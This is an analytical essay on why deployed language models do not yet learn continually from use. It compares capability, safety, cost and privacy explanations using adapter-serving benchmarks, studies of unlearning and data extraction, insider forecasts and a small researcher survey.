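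*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that works this way. It keeps all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copies only those in use to the chip. The table shows how many requests per second one A100 chip handled with a model of 7 billion weights.

| Method | 5 adapters | 100 adapters | 2,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, with each adapter computed separately | 8.05 | 7.99 | 7.61 |
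| A full copy of the model for each adapter | 2.04 | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Shared weights, with one adapter swapped in at a time | 0.88 | 0.25 | Not tested |

Going from 5 adapters to 2,000 reduced speed by only about 5%, because a batch holds a limited number of requests and so uses a limited number of adapters. But in these tests some adapters were used much more often than others, so several requests in a batch could share one. If every user had a personal adapter, almost every request in a batch would need a different one.

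*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that variety by raising the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128. The time per token rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds for a model with 3 billion weights and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds for one with 7 billion, so the same chip produced less than half as many tokens per second. Part of the slowdown occurred because the software reserved space for the full batch for every adapter. Fixing this cut the time spent on adapters by about 28% at 128 adapters.

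Li and colleagues saved more by switching the adapter off partway through an answer. The adapter processes the user's request and perhaps the first few tokens of the reply, then the shared model finishes without it. Together, the two changes allowed up to three times as many requests to be handled, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points. On a medical exam, one model lost only 0.6 points when its adapter was switched off after a single token, but stopping early reduced accuracy more on school maths and science questions.

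Smaller adapters also help. *Scute* (2026) reports that one mid-range chip could hold 1,024 customers' adapters at once when each took up only a few megabytes, compared with 340 megabytes for a rank-64 LoRA adapter. Costs also seem to grow in proportion to use. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), 4 servers handled about 32 requests per second and 12 handled about 96, with the number of adapters growing at the same rate.

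Most of these measurements come from laboratories and small models. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) has data from a commercial service, but one that generates images. Requests with one adapter took 39.2 seconds on average, and requests with none took 23.6. The service merges the adapter into the model's weights for each request, which the better language-model systems avoid.

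### Storage for a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and gives each of them a 100-megabyte adapter. The adapters would take up

$$1.2 \times 10^{9} \times 100\ \text{MB} = 120\ \text{petabytes}$$

while 20 kilobytes of notes for each user, or several thousand words, would take up 24 terabytes. The adapters need 5,000 times as much space, but they are still affordable. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the adapters would cost $2.4 million a month, which is a fifth of a cent per user. The notes would cost about $480.

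Training would probably cost far more than storage. If training and testing each update cost one cent, updating every user's adapter once a week would cost $12 million a week, or over $600 million a year, which is more than 20 times the cost of storage. A cent would not buy much testing, and the developer could not skip the tests because an adapter can weaken skills the shared model already had.

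Notes also make a model more expensive to run, because it has to read them again for each new task. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) gives the example of one H100 chip running a model with 8 billion weights. The chip produces around 10,000 tokens per second for all users combined when each has about 1,000 tokens in the context window, but only around 130 when each has 128,000. The users share the weights, but each needs a separate KV cache, which grows with the context and leaves room in memory for fewer users at once.

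An adapter can therefore save money for someone who uses it enough. If it costs $C$ to train and test and saves $s$ on each request, it pays for itself after $C/s$ requests. Suppose, using invented prices, that it costs \$5 and saves the model from reading 20,000 tokens of notes per request at \$1 per million tokens. That saves two cents per request, so the adapter pays for itself after 250 requests. An accounts assistant that does 50 tasks a day would reach that number in a week, but a person who asks a chatbot three questions a week would need more than a year and a half. Providers can also lower the cost of rereading notes by keeping the cache, which would raise the number of requests needed. Cost is thus a good reason not to train an adapter for every user of a free chatbot, but it shouldn't stop a provider from offering one to a busy firm.

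### Leaks, contracts and deletion

Suppose the accounts assistant sees a supplier's bank details while working for one firm. If the developer trains the shared weights on that conversation, the model might reveal the details to someone at another firm. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2021) showed that language models can repeat their training data word for word. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduced hundreds of passages, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses that appeared in only one training document. Developers have since learned to reduce memorisation, such as by removing duplicate text. But a firm's conversations are full of details that appear nowhere else, and those are often the details the firm wants its assistant to learn.

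Many business customers avoid this risk through terms like OpenAI's, which exclude their content from training by default. Such terms make it hard to pool the experience of many firms, which would be the easiest way to get enough feedback. The firm in the earlier example needed 240 days to grade enough tasks to detect an improvement of two percentage points. A hundred similar firms could do it together in about two and a half days if they shared their data.

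The terms do not rule out a private adapter for a firm that asks for one, like those Google already offers for Gemini. It would keep the bank details away from other firms, but it could still leak information within the firm. If the assistant learned from both the payroll office and the sales team, a salesperson might get it to reveal a colleague's salary. With notes, the scaffold can check who is asking before it retrieves anything. An adapter has no such check, so the firm would need a separate one for each group of people with the same access rights. Jessy Lin, a co-founder of Engram, told Sequoia Capital that even in ChatGPT she would prefer to keep her personal and work memories separate.

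Information is also harder to delete from a model's weights than from stored notes. People in the European Union can often require a company to erase their personal data. The company can delete a note and any copies or summaries, but a former employee's address isn't stored in a single weight that it could remove. The reliable method is to train again without the data, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model but practical for an adapter if the company has kept the rest of the training data.

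Researchers have developed cheaper methods, called unlearning, which adjust the weights to remove particular knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested several in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They then retrained the model on some of the facts the methods were meant to remove. This restored 88% of its original accuracy on other targeted facts that were not in the retraining data. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, so they would do little to satisfy someone who had asked for erasure.

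### When a better model arrives every few months

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in February 2026 that frequent releases make weight updates a poor investment. A firm that trains its lessons into one model has to repeat the training when a better model comes out, or keep using the older one. He expected skill files and the context window to work well enough instead. The economist Samuel Hammond wrote that month that true continual learning may add little to in-context learning as long as smarter models keep arriving every few months. In-context learning, he added, also avoids some of the privacy problems.

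Models overtake one another quickly. Epoch AI tracks which model scores highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each and 98 days at most.

These figures exaggerate how often a firm would need to switch. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress adds about two points. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about eight points. A new leader may also come from a different company, which matters less to a firm that is satisfied with its supplier. Anthropic's releases are a better guide for a firm that uses Claude. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5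 after 12 weeks, and Fable 5.2 came 10 weeks later. But Anthropic will keep Fable 5.1 available for at least a year, so a firm could skip several releases.

When the firm starts again with a new model, it can train an adapter on any corrections and worked examples it has kept. If that took one day every ten weeks, the firm would lack an up-to-date adapter about 1.4% of the time. Feedback on the old model's own attempts would be less useful, because the new model makes different mistakes. The argument is therefore strongest against learning like Cursor's, which depends on fresh data from the current model.

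A firm that wants to train a model's weights itself needs access to them, which usually means choosing an openly available model. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Training on the firm's own data would have to improve the model enough to make up for that lag.

At present, improving a released model may help less than waiting for the next one. Dan Biderman, Engram's other founder, said in the Sequoia Capital interview that someone who spent all their time improving a frontier model's instructions and skill files would make little progress and would do better to wait for the next version. His company is betting that training on a team's own data can change this, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefit of waiting.

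The main reply to Mowshowitz and Hammond is that the next general model will not know what a particular firm knows. Lin points out that much of what people want a model to learn is private and will never appear in a developer's training data. Two firms may also want the same task done in opposite ways, and one shared model cannot adopt both as its default, however intelligent it is. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* adds that developers discard much of what their models could learn from real organisations. It estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and that serving them does little to improve the model.

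The reply shows that even a better model would need to learn on the job, but not that the learning has to happen in the weights, since notes can also hold private knowledge. Mowshowitz and Hammond's argument is weaker for lessons that are both private and hard to write down, such as how to recognise a suspicious invoice, because a new release will not supply them and notes may not convey them.

### What better learning would fix

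If researchers found a method that could learn a general lesson from one correction, leave other skills intact and remove the lesson on request, training would cost less because each update would need fewer examples. Testing would also be cheaper because there would be less damage to look for. A small firm could learn from its own work without pooling data, so its contract would matter less. Moving to a new model would take little time, and deletion would no longer require retraining. To the extent that cost, privacy and short product cycles hold developers back, they do so because of capability limits.

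Even with the same method, a batch with 128 different adapters would run more slowly than one with eight, and developers would still be unwilling to hand over the weights of their best models. Firms would still have to decide which employees may see which facts. Contracts would still prevent developers from training a shared model on confidential work, even if the model never repeated any of it. These obstacles don't depend on how well models learn, but developers and their customers can get around most of them by paying more or by keeping separate adapters. Whether they would bother depends on how much an adapter improves the work, which is again a matter of capability.

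## Which explanation fits what developers say and do?

The public record fits a capability limit better than it fits safety or cost alone. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because some of the best-known facts fit all three explanations and the leading developers say little about whether their internal systems learn from use.

### What each explanation predicts

If models can't yet learn well from use, start-ups, developers of openly available models and frontier laboratories should all have the same problem. Safety concerns would hold back only the developers that share them, and would mostly affect what they release. A laboratory that considered its continual learner too risky to sell could still use it for its own engineering, and a less cautious rival might sell one. If cost is the obstacle, learning from use should appear first in narrow products where one shared model serves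 all users and they provide plenty of feedback. If notes and long context windows already work well enough, developers should have little interest in updating weights.

| Main obstacle | What we would expect | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No general-purpose continual learner anywhere, even inside laboratories | No one has announced one, but internal use is unknown |
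| Safety | Continual learners inside laboratories first, then from less cautious developers | No laboratory has reported using one, and no less cautious developer has announced one |
| Cost, privacy and short product cycles | Learning first in narrow products with one shared model, then for clients who can pay for their own weights | Cursor fits the first part, and Trajectory's weekly retraining partly fits the second |
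| None, because notes and context are enough | Better memory features and little work on weight updates | Memory features have spread, but work on weight updates continues |

An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. For two explanations $A$ and $B$ and an observation $E$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

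A successful prediction can be weak evidence for an explanation if the other explanation predicts nearly the same thing. Suppose we initially consider cost and capability equally likely to be the main obstacle. If an observation had a 90% chance of occurring under the cost explanation and an 80% chance under the capability explanation, making that observation would raise the probability of the cost explanation from 50% to only about 53%.

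### Facts that fit several explanations

Cursor's practice fits all three explanations. It updates one shared model for a narrow purpose with feedback from a huge number of programmers, as the cost explanation predicts. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* attributes the same pattern to a capability limit, since weight updates need so many examples that a product can learn only what millions of users teach it at once. The safety explanation fits too, because a coding tool is less risky to experiment on than a general chatbot.

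The usual practice of releasing fixed models doesn't help distinguish between the explanations either, because a developer would work this way whether it lacked the technology for continual learning, feared it or found it too expensive.

Dwarkesh Patel gives more weight to the laboratories' spending. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this work would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job, and he infers that the laboratories expect their models to stay poor at learning from experience.

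One objection is that it costs less to teach a skill once than to have every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company. The spending has other possible explanations. A laboratory that expected to solve continual learning in 2028 would still need something to sell in 2026. A laboratory that already had a learning model but didn't dare release it might still want to build skills into the fixed models it sold.

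### Developers with fewer reasons to hold back

Open models are a better test of the safety explanation. Anyone can download a model such as Kimi K2.5 and keep training it, whatever the safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic think. A firm could do this on its own computers, which would also avoid some privacy problems. If caution at the leading laboratories were the only obstacle, we would expect someone to have used an open model to build a general-purpose assistant that learns from each user, but no one has announced one.

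This is fairly good evidence that safety is not the whole explanation. It is not conclusive, because open models trail the best closed ones, and the companies that build on them may lack the computing power or expertise. A firm might also have built such an assistant for its own staff without disclosing it.

Start-ups with business clients also provide a test of the cost explanation, because a large company could afford its own adapter and the staff to test it. Yet Trajectory still retrains its clients' models weekly, with people in control of the training, and a co-founder of Engram says the company's approach needs research breakthroughs. So far, clients' willingness to pay has not been enough to produce an assistant that reliably teaches itself.

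The view that nothing important is missing has some support among users. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 looks through his earlier projects before starting a complex new one. It might find that a tool needed an unusual data-processing step two months earlier, and plan for it. Ball struggled to see how this differed from learning on the job, and it required no change to the model's weights.

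However, many researchers are still working on the problem. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (August 2026) treats continual learning for frontier models as the first priority on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It also says that a well-organised system of models, memory and tools could come close, but that there is no complete theory of how such a system learns. People who study continual learning have an obvious reason to consider it important, so their interest is only moderate evidence that notes are not enough.

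### What insiders have said

The most optimistic statements came from Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". In December, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports that these remarks led some people online to wonder whether Anthropic knew something other researchers did not.

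Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more cautious. In October 2025 he said that it would take about a decade to fix the problems with AI agents. That estimate covered several weaknesses, including limited intelligence and poor computer use as well as the lack of continual learning. Transformer also quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" major papers away from solving continual learning.

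| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does | Open |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress | June 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | A satisfying solution in 2026 | No public sign of one based on weight updates |
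| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Laboratories will probably release something in 2026 that they call continual learning, with human-level learning 5 to 10 years further off | Memory features have improved, but none of the leading laboratories has announced a self-updating model |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context will be good enough, and this will be clear within the year | Still disputed |

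Kokotajlo expects faster progress than Patel because he thinks AI will first become better than people at programming and then speed up research on everything else, including learning. Patel doubts that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. A commenter on his December essay replies that the system would only need to speed up the usual research process, for example by doing 5 to 15 years of work in 1 to 3.

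These forecasters disagree about how hard the problem is, but they all treat it as technical. None suggests that a finished system is waiting for a safety team's approval. This slightly favours the capability explanation, though employees have reasons to sound optimistic about their company's research and to keep quiet about its unreleased models.

Outside the frontier laboratories, researchers also tend to give technical reasons. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Google's Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough" and that people still had to supply such systems with neatly packaged data. Ali Behrouz, the method's lead author, doubted that it was enough. In a March 2026 paper described in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik blame the way current systems separate learning by observation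 from learning by action. They propose a third component that would decide when and how to learn. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) similarly traces the lack of continual learning to an architecture with no mechanism for learning over several timescales.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident about catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind his continual backprop algorithm. But he also considers language models only about a quarter of intelligence, so he is not claiming that curing forgetting would solve the whole problem. He and Javed have founded a start-up, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

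Gabe Goodhart of IBM is one of the few people at a developer to name an obstacle other than capability limits, which is customers' trust in fixed weights. But in the same interview, IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, he says that Google's results do not solve forgetting, so his account supports more than one explanation.

### The prediction for 2026

In early December, Douglas's prediction had less than a month left and looked likely to fail if "solved" means that general-purpose models update their own weights from use. In late August, *Coasean economics of agent swarms* described continual learning as "entirely explicit", meaning that it relies on scaffolds and text files. "Entirely" is too strong, given products such as Cursor, but the description fits the frontier models. The essay describes a model that updates its weights every night as something for the future.

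In his 2026 essay on learning on the job, Patel describes a similar system, set at the end of 2027. An assistant would work with someone for a week, and if that person gave it a thumbs-up, the developer would train the week's lessons into the base model. Each user would then benefit from what the model had learned with everyone else.

Douglas did not define "satisfying", so his prediction is hard to judge. Under the broad definition of continual learning, he could point to better memory in ChatGPT and Claude. He could also be right about a system that Anthropic has not announced.

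### Whether laboratories use it internally

Participants in an online forum have speculated that a laboratory may already have continual learning that is good enough for internal use. One of them describes a model that would keep learning while staff checked the quality of each change and corrected its behaviour. The laboratory might release frozen snapshots after a delay, unless the model had picked up company secrets. This participant sees no reason to think anyone has made continual learning reliable enough to run at thousands of firms without such supervision.

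Another participant replies that a system needing so much supervision has not fully solved continual learning, because a sufficiently capable one could maintain itself. The two largely agree about the technology and differ over what to call it. Alternatively, the learning may work but use about as much computing power as training a large model. A laboratory could then run a few copies for itself but not one for each customer. The discussion offers no direct evidence that such a system exists, so these explanations are conjecture.

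No frontier laboratory had publicly reported a model that continually updates its weights from internal use. Anthropic came closest in September 2026, when it described conditions that would suit one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August, and Claude led 26% of its model research and development. This work would be a very rich source of experience, and much of it is code that a computer can check. But the reported figures cover how much work Claude does and how people supervise it, not whether its weights change as a result.

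Anthropic said at the time that laboratories should do everything possible to narrow the gap between what they know and what the public knows. This makes its silence about internal continual learning slightly stronger evidence that it had no such system, although a company could still keep one secret for commercial reasons. Claude Fable 5.2 also has the same listed knowledge cutoff as Fable 5.1. This is weak evidence against such a system, because we might expect a later cutoff if Fable 5.2 were a new snapshot of a model that never stopped learning, but the date may describe only the pretraining data.

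Even confirmed internal use of continual learning would not prove that safety is the main obstacle to release. A laboratory training a model on its own engineers' work needs only one set of weights, has fewer outside secrets to protect, and can tolerate a high cost. We would therefore also expect internal use if cost were the main obstacle. If the system worked only with constant supervision, its unreliability would also be a capability limit.

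### A small survey of safety researchers

In a 2026 survey, seven AI safety researchers estimated the chance that agents capable of continual learning would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. The seven were not a random sample, and the survey's organisers describe it as a low-effort exercise. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such researchers below 50% would run from about 29% to 96%. Their answers to each of the three forecasting questions also ranged over 70 percentage points.

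The comments are more useful than the totals. One researcher gave a 40% chance of widespread use, but would raise this to about 65% for working prototypes held back by problems such as cost, reliability or security. If the higher figure includes the cases of widespread use, the researcher saw about a 25% chance that continual learning would work in some form but not be widely used. That 25% covers several explanations, including capability limits, because poor reliability is one.

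Another respondent argued that laboratories have not introduced continual learning because they cannot know what users will write and so cannot control how the model will end up behaving. This is the safety explanation, but it comes from one anonymous researcher. A third respondent thought that continual learning might be much closer than the survey assumed, because agents inside laboratories may already use code and skill files to share much of what they learn.

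### Signs that the capability limit is easing

The UK government's AI Security Institute includes continual learning after deployment among eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most intellectual work. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues based the indicators on a literature review, a workshop and expert interviews. They concluded that, as of September 2025, AI systems were not adaptable enough for such automation.

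AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) reports that current systems arguably have no natural mechanism for improving on their own through real-world experience after release. Some of the experts interviewed thought that AGI would be impossible without this ability. Most of the interviewees believed that making language models larger would be enough to reach AGI, so the group was not selected for scepticism. Because most held this view, AISI warns that its report does not represent the full range of expert opinion.

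Two other assessments treat continual learning as a technical gap. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025) scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% on a broad test of abilities, but gave both models zero for long-term memory storage. The article predicted that fixing this would take a breakthrough, though probably not a completely new approach to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several possible futures for 2030, which are not forecasts. In one, developers struggle with limits in continual learning and several other areas, and assistants remember relevant facts but still lack a robust ability to learn new skills.

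AISI suggests watching whether methods that let models adapt their own weights, such as SEAL, move from laboratory demonstrations into real use. By early December 2026, this had only partly happened. Cursor and Trajectory had updated the weights of models in real products, but their staff designed the rewards or oversaw the training. The experiments in which a model chose how to edit weights were still in the laboratory.
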